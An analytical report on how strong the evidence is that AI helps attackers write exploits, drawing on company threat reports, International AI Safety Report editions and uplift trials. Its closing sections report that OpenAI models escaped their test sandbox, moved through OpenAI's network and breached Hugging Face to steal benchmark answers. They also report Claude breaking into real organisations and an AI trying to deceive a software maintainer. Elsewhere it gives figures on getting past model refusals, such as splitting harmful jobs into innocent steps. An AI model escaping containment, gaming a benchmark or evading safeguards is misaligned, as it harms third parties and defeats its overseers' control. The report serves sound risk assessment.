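| Anthropic, September 2026 | GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | Helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw | Yes, on at least four websites | Let one person run a campaign that once needed a skilled team |
| Google, November 2026 | Unidentified, with notes in Russian | Turned fixes into exploits and launched them | Probably, but no count | Removed the need for a person at this stage |

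APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking a model to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. A skilled person could do this dull work for any one flaw, but AI made it practical for many. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that attackers would use AI on known flaws first.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group also described a group that posed as a security expert and asked Gemini to help find serious flaws in internet routers. Another group experimented with a plug-in that gave Claude 85,000 old vulnerability reports so that it would approach code more like an experienced researcher. Google does not say that either effort produced a working exploit.

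### The first zero-day exploit that Google thought AI had written

The criminals in the table had a script that used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The flaw let them skip the second step of signing in, such as typing a code from a phone. They planned to use it against many victims at once. Google found it first and told the tool's maker, which released a fix. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably also interfered with it.

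Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped criminals find and exploit the flaw. It didn't believe they had used Gemini, so it had no log of the model's use and based its judgment on the script. The code contained many textbook-style explanations, had an unusually neat layout, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Criminals rarely explain their code to one another this way, and a person would have little reason to invent an official-looking score.

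These details are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since someone could have found it without AI and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google's argument for AI discovery is that the flaw was a logic mistake, an exception that the developer should not have built in. Older scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, while language models can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. That makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't rule out that a person found the flaw.

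The exploit was also fairly modest, since an attacker needed a valid username and password to use it. The flaw was more like the cinema's missing check on ticket orders than the memory flaws in ExploitBench, so the case doesn't show that criminals could get AI to break into a hardened browser.

### Anthropic's exploit foundry and the activist

GTG-10007, which Anthropic called an exploit foundry, came closer to that kind of work. At least two of its operators were computing undergraduates at a university in China's Hunan province. The operators had built a system in which Claude examined the code of commercial security products, guessed where the flaws were, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in a lab, even while the operators were away. In one month it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances, which sit at the edge of an organisation's network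 and control what gets in.

The word "possible" is important because Claude has a record of overstating its findings. But in its lab, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product, and it had working exploits for several families of appliance. Anthropic also saw the group try to break into the same kinds of appliance belonging to government organisations around the world. The company doesn't say whether any of those attempts succeeded, or whether they used the new flaws or older ones.

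The group's confirmed break-ins were simpler. It took student data from an education company and got into a retailer's systems. When the operators took a direct part, they often relied on weak or stolen passwords and on control panels left open to the internet. This is perhaps the clearest example of attackers who gained the ability to write exploits but got into most places without it.

The best-documented case of an AI-assisted exploit that worked on real victims involves GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a password. The flaw was a zero-day if WordPress's developers didn't know about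 it, though Anthropic doesn't call it one.

The evidence of AI involvement is stronger here than in Google's case, because Anthropic has a record of the session in which the exploit was written and doesn't have to infer it from the style of the code. The record may not show where the idea for the attack came from, since a person can already know about a flaw before starting a session.

The exploit was only part of the campaign. GTG-50029 got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, and Anthropic says the exploit compromised at least four websites. In another case, the attacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, through a search page that a campaign-software company had left exposed.

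#### Where the harm came from

Anthropic argues that attention to AI-written exploits misses the larger risk, which is AI helping at every stage of an attack. Its own cases support this. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters mostly began their attacks with stolen passwords and keys. After breaking into one software company, they reached the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

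The suspected Midnight Blizzard operation relied mainly on tricking people into signing in. Its AI agents watched for security products that had detected the group's malware, then rebuilt the malware until those products no longer detected it. Anthropic also lists a set of iPhone exploits among the group's tools but does not say that Claude wrote them.

Anthropic judges how much AI helps attackers by the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. It concluded that AI had closed much of the gap between state hackers and lone criminals. But it has no comparison group, so its investigators use their knowledge of earlier attacks to estimate what an attacker could have done without Claude. The estimate is most convincing for the activist, who worked alone to build a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records, and least convincing for Midnight Blizzard, which was already highly capable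 before it had AI.

All these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its strongest models for exploits. The misuse in the report therefore involved models that had their safeguards on and were weaker than those at the top of the benchmarks.

### Autumn 2026: exploits without a person

In September, Google's analysts had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one that came close. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to collect thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems along the way.

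Two months later, Google announced that it had found a system called exploit_agent on a server its owner had left exposed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes how the system compares popular web applications before and after each fix to locate the flaw, then drafts an exploit and launches it. Xiao and colleagues had warned about this attack on n-days, but exploit_agent carries it out without a person. The system was connected to several commercial models and to others running locally, so no single AI company would have seen all of its work.

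The server also held data stolen from victims, and the attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The data is evidence of real break-ins, but it's unclear how many came from AI-written exploits, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and Google's published account gives no success rate. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a note in the system's settings that calls it a "pilot", so its owner may still have been testing it.

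Google described this as the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without a person involved. Such claims cover only what the reporting company has noticed. Anthropic had already reported in September on a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, whose agents looked for flaws in live web applications and tried to exploit them unsupervised.

This way of working is spreading through ready-made tools. Several groups now use open-source agent systems built for security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using the most prominent of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. The tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change approach when something fails. They are noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but Google expects them to become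 quieter. The NCSC described the same pattern in Britain later that month.

#### Known flaws or zero-days?

Google thinks attackers may get more from AI by using it on known flaws, because the fix narrows the search. The PaperCut case shows how quickly AI can produce such exploits. In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws in the company's print-management software before the flaws were announced. Within a day of the announcement, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after it, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, tracked that campaign, and investigators believe its exploits also came from language models. Nobody has said that AI wrote the exploits used before the announcement.

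Zero-days have still become more common. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, and found that disclosed flaws and exploits had nearly doubled since January. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

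The rise is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. One month is a small sample, and defenders are searching harder, which also uncovers more zero-days. Google's individual cases are better evidence of what AI contributed, and they include only one zero-day exploit that Google has attributed to an AI model.

Many AI-written exploits also fail. Markovic reports that defenders now face large numbers of them that "are claimed to work but don't". Checking them takes time, both for defenders and for attackers who try to use them.

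## How did the International AI Safety Report's conclusions change?

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews all three kinds of evidence, including companies' threat reports, so each edition shows what a large group of researchers accepted at the time. In May 2024 the report concluded that AI models could manage only basic hacking tasks. By February 2026 it described models as particularly good at finding flaws and found strong evidence that attackers were using them. It still concluded that no model could carry out a whole attack alone. Nine weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which took over a simulated company network in AISI's tests.

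### Who writes it

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support the report. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. The first involved 75 experts and the 2026 edition more than 100. Governments nominate most of the advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The writers don't recommend policies.

The United States had an official on the panel for the first two editions. It isn't among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition, although most of the companies whose models are relevant to this report are American. Several of those companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition.

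The International AI Safety Report includes no tests of its own, so the quality of each edition is limited by what others have published. It marks each source from an AI company with an asterisk, which is useful in the cyber sections because they rely heavily on such sources.

### The conclusions, edition by edition

| Edition | What models could do | Main evidence | Do attackers or defenders gain more? |
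|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Basic and narrow tasks, but not multi-step attacks | Academic experiments | No substantial evidence of a shift towards attackers |
| First full report, January 2025 | Tasks of low and medium complexity | Benchmarks, and a zero-day found with Google's AI | Unclear, with attackers gaining only under specific conditions |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Find and fix flaws, but struggle with whole attacks | The NCSC's 2025 assessment, hacking contests | Unclear |
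| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Refers back to October | Research on safeguards | – |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Particularly good at finding flaws and writing malicious code | Contests, benchmarks, threat reports | Uncertain, and partly dependent on who gets access |

#### May 2024

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), described models that could break into a highly insecure website but failed at tasks that needed planning over many steps. It found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated hacking and tip the balance towards attackers, but predicted that AI would reduce the cost of attacks and the skill they require.

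The International AI Safety Report also suggested that models lacked the ability to plan, and that a model with it might navigate complex networks and exploit flaws at scale without human guidance. AISI's later tests on simulated networks measured much the same thing.

#### January 2025

Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described "significant progress" in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the flaws in software from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, detected 21%. The best score on Cybench rose from 10% with one Claude model to 17.5% with a later one. Google's Big Sleep system had helped find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and SQLite's developers then fixed it.

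These figures are weaker evidence about exploits than they look. The chart's caption first describes progress at finding and exploiting flaws, but then presents the DARPA and Cybench scores as detection rates. Cybench requires a model to break in and retrieve a flag, so the caption mixes up two skills that can improve at different speeds.

The International AI Safety Report made more cautious claims about exploits when it discussed them separately. Experts still had to contribute a lot of specialist knowledge to get useful help with exploitation, and without guidance no model had solved a Cybench task that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. One wrong character can make an attack fail. The report described the risk as "growing but currently limited" and at least partly manageable.

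The International AI Safety Report predicted that attackers would come out ahead only if AI automated tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers got the best models and some defenders did not. It gave hospitals as an example of such defenders, because they have small security budgets and many old systems. It also warned of a transition period in which attackers could use AI to search old code that no defender had yet checked with the same tools.

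#### October and November 2025

By the autumn of 2025, an annual report was too slow to keep up with AI, so the team announced in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that it would publish shorter "Key Updates" between full editions. The first came out on 15 October and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

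The first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), gave the series' only numerical probability on cyber attacks, a 95–100% chance that AI would make them more effective by 2027. The figure comes from an NCSC assessment, which the update also cited for three other points: attackers now exploited some flaws within days of disclosure, AI could make large attacks cheaper, and people working with AI were the main near-term threat. The NCSC and the Key Update are therefore not independent sources for any of these four claims.

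The new test evidence was again about finding flaws. In the final of DARPA's contest, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%. That result does not show whether the system could have written exploits for them.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. It estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones. It reported that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A model's refusals are therefore a weak barrier to someone who wants an exploit and is willing to keep asking.

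#### February 2026

In the second full report, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI could do more of the work in an attack, but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one in the real world. Models still ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple mistakes. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a contest for professionals.

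The edition comes closest to a conclusion about AI-written exploits in real attacks in one row of a table, on "attack development and weaponisation". The writers thought AI had helped attackers use new flaws sooner, but that its role was "likely secondary to other factors". They could not tell whether it had let anyone carry out substantial attacks beyond their own skill. The evidence of AI use quoted there concerns malware and a worm (malware that spreads by itself), not exploits. In early 2026, the writers had little direct evidence either way about exploits written with AI.

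The summary contains a mistake that makes AI look stronger. According to the summary, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws "in real software" and so placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. In the main text, the 77% refers to flaws that DARPA's organisers planted, in a final where the competitors used AI systems. The summary seems to have merged two contests. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, avoids this mistake because it repeats the top-5% ranking without the 77%.

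### New results, new wording or new scope?

Some of the differences between editions come from better models. Others come from what the writers chose to cover and how they phrased it.

| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Basic tasks (May 2024) become low- and medium-complexity tasks (January 2025) | New model results, especially for o1 |
| State hackers "exploring" AI (January 2025) become "strong evidence" of active use by states and criminals (February 2026) | More threat reports |
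| "Identifying and exploiting" flaws (January 2025) becomes "discovering" flaws and "writing malicious code" (February 2026) | Wording |
| The description of the risk as partly manageable disappears after January 2025 | Wording |
| Automated deception of people, such as phishing, is a headline point in May 2024 and outside the cyber section by February 2026 | Scope |
| "No substantial evidence" of a shift towards attackers (May 2024) becomes "unclear" (January 2025) | Mostly wording |

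The word "exploiting" dropped out of the headline finding in the 2026 edition (third row) because the headline featured the skill with the most evidence. The change does not reflect less confidence in models' ability to exploit flaws. A chart in the same edition shows improvement on a test of automated exploitation, along with three other cyber tests.

The evidence in the second row reflects both how much attackers misuse AI and how much of that misuse companies disclose. AI companies published far more about misuse in 2025 than before, so the evidence would have grown even if the amount of misuse had stayed the same.

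The second full International AI Safety Report also narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, dropping subjects such as bias and copyright. This had little effect on the cyber section, apart from the separate treatment of phishing, but it means that a longer or more prominent cyber section isn't by itself a sign of greater concern.

The International AI Safety Report's assessment of the balance between attackers and defenders has barely changed. Each edition lists reasons why either side might gain, without concluding which will. That was reasonable when most of the evidence came from tests of models working alone, since such tests don't measure how quickly real organisations find and fix flaws in their software.

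### What each edition came too early to include

The first full report was finished on 5 December 2024 and published in January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which far outperformed earlier models on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that AI had become more capable since the report was written. He had no cyber results for o3, but pointed out that earlier gains in programming had brought more evidence of hacking risks.

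The First Key Update reached readers more quickly, but it came out a month before Anthropic described an important case, the GTG-1002 spying campaign, in November 2025. The 2026 edition covers that campaign, and the newest dated evidence in its cyber section is also from November 2025.

The report therefore could not include most of the results that now matter for exploit writing. In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model High for cyber capability for the first time. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits than earlier models. In May researchers published the first public benchmarks hard enough to measure such a model, and Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an AI had written.

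Anyone reading the 2026 edition this December is relying on year-old cyber evidence. Even if the report were updated every six months, the length of task that models can complete would more than double between editions at the pace AISI estimated in February.

The US government has acted on newer evidence than the report contained. According to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, it asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, and later had OpenAI limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The latest full edition of the report was a few months old by then.

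### Since February 2026

Bengio also co-chairs a separate United Nations panel on AI, which published a preliminary report on 1 July. That report is much broader, with security forming part of one of its seven areas, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2026 safety report has a narrower scope than the previous one, partly to complement the panel's work.

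Bengio has since gone further than the February text, speaking for himself and not for the report's writers or advisory panel. In September, he told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled AI agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

The difference mostly reflects what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Because they attacked a real company, the February finding that nobody had reported an autonomous attack is out of date. But the attack began as a test that went wrong, and the February section is about criminals and states using AI on purpose. The closest cases to a deliberate autonomous attack came in the autumn, when Google and Anthropic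 described attackers whose systems exploited flaws in web applications unsupervised.

### Too cautious or too alarmed?

Events since February are the best argument that the 2026 edition was too cautious. It correctly explained why the models of 2025 could not complete attacks, but gave little warning of how soon models would overcome those obstacles. By April two models could sometimes take over AISI's simulated company network, a task that requires keeping track of a long plan and recovering from errors.

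Some outside readers drew firmer conclusions from the same evidence. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis that shares the report's title, judges that exposure to cyber risk is "likely to increase" in the near term even as AI improves defences, because of an asymmetry between attackers and defenders. The original report had described part of that asymmetry, which is that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check that an AI tool is reliable, while attackers don't need one. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November appears to support BISI's forecast, though those attacks used known weaknesses.

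The argument that the edition overstated the danger rests on its summary. The summary merges the two contests and treats the GTG-1002 campaign as an established example of a semi-autonomous attack, although several security researchers had objected that Anthropic published no evidence others could check. The main text is more careful and attributes the claim of 80–90% automation to "one AI developer", but many readers see only the summary. *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*, by the security events organiser Black Hat MEA, describes semi-autonomous attacks as "already operationally real" based on the report, but treats the lack of fully autonomous ones as good news.

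Bengio and colleagues call the general problem behind both complaints the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may commit to measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. The report therefore states what is known and what is missing, and leaves the decision to governments. For exploit writing, this approach has conveyed the limits of the evidence better than the pace of change. The 2026 edition noted, for instance, that outside researchers had reportedly used better tools to get more cyber ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown.

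## How strong is the evidence that AI helps people write exploits?

There is strong evidence that models can write exploits, but much less evidence that they help people write more or better ones. A few controlled studies have compared people hacking with and without AI. They used models from 2025 or earlier and found mostly small or uncertain gains, and none has a separate headline result for exploit writing. The claim that AI helps attackers therefore rests mainly on tests of models working alone and on threat reports, which have no comparison group.

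### Studies of people with and without AI

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in attacking systems, and half were technical people from other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack with only search engines, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model.

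Three later studies used newer tools. Aguirre and colleagues, in a study for AISI, gave half of their 157 participants access to leading models and the other half none. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (a "script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker), by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested novices on eight simple attack tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) had 48 people each reverse engineer one program with AI and one without.

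| Study | AI | Novices with AI | Experienced people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 405B | Completed 22% more phases of the attack | Completed 6% fewer phases |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 percentage points more likely to finish the easiest attack | 5 points more likely |
| Che and colleagues | Code from mid-2025 models | Got 0.88 steps further per task | Not tested |
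| EURECOM | Assistant built into reverse engineering software | Understood code at about twice the rate | No significant gain |

Neither of the differences Meta found was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. No novice finished a whole attack, even with the model. Everyone spent the first hour without the model and then used it, so some of the novices' gain may have come from practice. One expert complained that the model did poorly at identifying specific exploits to try.

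AISI's trial avoided the practice problem by assigning participants at random, but most of the gains it measured were not statistically significant either. Nearly all participants failed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping people get started. That result is weak evidence about exploit writing because exploits are usually written later in an attack.

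In about a fifth of sessions in the EURECOM study, people followed a false lead from the model, such as a flaw that didn't exist, and some took up to twice as long as a result. The feature for finding vulnerabilities was the only one whose use was associated with worse understanding of the program. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term on the grounds that the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

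Hacking competitions give mixed evidence on who benefits from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a contest held by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, describes Hack The Box results from August in which teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

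Skill at using AI may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), contestants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI got competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little experience of AI solved few challenges. A study that groups people only by hacking skill would not detect this difference.

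### A trial that was out of date within a month

AISI's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published it in late May. In June, four of the same researchers published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which they gave the trial's exercises to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that needed no security knowledge. Participants in the trial had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours.

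Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is probably close to true, but no novices took part in the retest. The researchers wrote the prompts and stepped in when a process hung, and a beginner might give up sooner or not know what to ask for. One model also used progress an earlier model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

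The trial found small, uncertain gains for people who asked a 2025 chatbot for advice. Given the retest, that result is poor evidence of how much a 2026 agent helps people who hand it the whole task.

### What small samples can support

A trial with too few participants can be inconclusive even if AI helps. Suppose 8 of 40 novices without AI finish an attack, compared with 15 of 40 with AI. The gain is 17.5 percentage points, about the size of the novices' gain in AISI's trial. But its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 37 points, so the result is consistent with AI being useless and with AI nearly tripling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, the trial would need about 100 novices in each group. AISI's trial had 157 participants, including those with technical training.

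Che and colleagues had the same problem, with only 38 people. Their main estimate, a gain of 0.88 steps, has an interval of 0.16 to 1.71, so the true gain could be trivial or large. The gain was no longer significant in a task-by-task analysis, probably because there were only eight tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows a single student, so it is useful for seeing how a beginner works with an AI agent but can't show how much beginners gain on average.

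Tests of models also use small samples. The table applies a standard exact method to four of AISI's results.

| Result | 95% interval for the model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 attempts at Zero Energy | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The first interval means that any true success rate between 7% and 65% is plausible. A model with a 7% rate would succeed in three or more of ten attempts less than 3% of the time, and a model with a 65% rate would succeed in three or fewer about as rarely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

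The Zero Energy results are much firmer, because even the low end of the interval, 74%, is a high success rate. But the intervals cover only further attempts at the same network. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times on one network, so the model's success rate on a different hardened network is much more uncertain than 74–100% suggests.

### From what a model can do to what attackers gain

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's first place on three exploit benchmarks was further evidence that the expertise needed to develop exploits "will drop significantly" as such models spread. This may well be right, but the benchmarks alone can't establish it. Attackers gain only if they can get the model to help, couldn't have got the exploit as easily without the model, and can make the exploit work on a defended target.

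The second condition depends on what people can do with existing tools, but the exploit benchmarks mainly compare models with one another. Suppose a model writes exploits for ten known flaws, and criminals already sell working exploits for eight of them. The model scores ten, but an attacker who can afford those eight gains only two new exploits and some savings, while an attacker who can't afford any gains all ten.

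A few studies compare AI with human experts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes ten professionals and several AI agents looking for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The study's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall and beat nine of the ten people. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which also used ten experts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex solved about half of the tasks that would take an expert three hours. Neither study measures how much better a person does with AI, or tests exploit writing separately from other hacking skills.

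Developers rarely compare how people perform with and without AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial, and it concerned biological weapons. That count apparently leaves out Meta's 2024 study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers' system cards give the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. For exploit writing, developers routinely publish only the score for AI alone.

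Most tests also leave out defenders, so they poorly predict what would happen at a company watching for attacks. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and respond to an attack. They add that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test without defenders can't measure.

#### Access and safeguards

Safeguards reduce how much help ordinary customers get from the strongest closed models. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that a restricted-access OpenAI model completed 95% of a set of security requests, while the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%. The *Cyber Weapon Index* from Booz Allen, an American consultancy, found in October 2026 that every leading US developer it tested now restricts autonomous attacks.

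A refusal may only slow a person down. In AISI's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when a harmful job arrived as a series of innocent-looking steps, even when the same models recognised the danger in a separate check. Both studies tested 2025 models, and developers have tightened their filters since. Safeguards on downloadable models are weaker still. CAISI reports that those on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits during government tests.

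### Who produces the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from companies that choose and run the tests on their own products and decide what to publish. When the tests become too easy, the companies rely on judgement instead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model already scored at or near the maximum on most of the relevant tests. That conclusion wasn't about exploits, but models are reaching the top of cyber tests too.

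Testers also withhold the details that outsiders would need to check their strongest results. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, left out the technical details of the flaws the model found because some may still be present in systems in use. This is a good reason, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers exploit it. Under responsible disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publish the details only once there is a fix.

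Disclosing a flaw also lets outsiders do some checking later. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 that could be combined to escape the browser's sandbox. Google fixed the problem and gave it an official record. Because Google competes with OpenAI and had no reason to exaggerate the discovery, its fix is good evidence that the problem was real, though it doesn't show how much of the work the model did.

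Responsible disclosure justifies keeping the flaws secret for a while, but companies could, without helping attackers, report how many targets they tried, how many attempts failed and how many hours people spent assisting the model.

Governments can check AI companies only if the companies cooperate. AISI can switch off developers' filters because it is, in its own words, a "trusted testing partner". If a company refused, AISI would be testing the filters as much as the model. So far, AISI has still published unwelcome findings. It named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that took unauthorised actions in its July tests, and described its own mistakes in the same report. It also designs its own test ranges, so a developer can't tune the test to suit its model.

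Intelligence agencies can't publish their secret sources without losing them, so outsiders can only check the agencies' forecasts, such as the NCSC's 2025 judgement on known flaws, against later events.

### How tests can understate ability

Many of these criticisms are reasons to think the published results are too alarming. But a test can also make a model look weaker than it is, and attackers don't have to follow a tester's limits on tools or money.

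*The Offensive Frontier* reports that only one of the 18 models Booz Allen tested on intrusions could carry out a complete attack alone. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos, but performed about as well as Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, which is software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen sells cyber services and benefits from alarm, but the university network study also suggests that the software around a model matters. In that study, Codex and another existing agent did worse than most of the professionals, while ARTEMIS, which directs several agents and checks their findings, did better than nearly all of them.

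A model's rank can therefore depend partly on how well the testers equipped it. If a government or company restricts only the models at the top of a benchmark, an attacker with a good harness may get similar results from a model near the bottom. The Booz Allen and university results are about whole intrusions, so they don't show that a harness would raise exploit scores by as much.

Low token limits have a similar effect, as AISI found on its ranges. The Lyptus estimate allowed each model two million tokens, a fiftieth of AISI's limit in those tests.

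Most tests also leave out the human who might guide the model, and studies that include people have their own limits. Volunteers have a few hours and little at stake, while a criminal can spend months learning which requests work. A trial could therefore find only a small gain, even if people would gain much more with practice.

A benchmark score can understate a model's ability because a determined attacker can get more out of the model with better tools and a bigger budget. It can also overstate how often attacks would succeed, because safeguards and alert defenders limit what the attacker can do with that ability. No study of exploit writing has measured both effects.

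### Models that broke into real systems

OpenAI (2026) reports that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while being tested on ExploitGym. The models started in an environment with no direct internet access. They found a zero-day in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, used it to get out, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then used stolen credentials and more zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and took the benchmark's answers from its database.

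This incident is some of the best evidence that a model's exploit ability carries over to the real world. The models attacked real products, without access to the source code, along a route nobody had planned. OpenAI drew the same conclusion, although the incident embarrassed the company. Unlike most test ranges, Hugging Face also had defenders. Its security team and their AI agents detected and stopped the attack, but only after the models had achieved their goal.

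The break-in doesn't provide a success rate. OpenAI's July account mentions "a substantial amount" of computing but gives no figure. The models included an unreleased prototype, and they ran with reduced refusals and without the filters that customers face. No attacker was using the models, so the break-in offers no comparison of a person's results with and without AI.

Anthropic's incidents are much weaker evidence about exploits. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without it. In six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. It used basic methods such as weak passwords, and didn't find or exploit any complex flaws. Six in 141,006 isn't a success rate, because the tests weren't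 meant to have Claude attack real targets. In AISI's July incident, the most serious attempt relied on deceiving the maintainer of a public software project, who rejected the malicious code.

The Anthropic cases are relevant to the objection that tests without defenders are unrealistic. Claude broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had noticed the intrusion. A test network without defenders may therefore be a fair model of many real ones.
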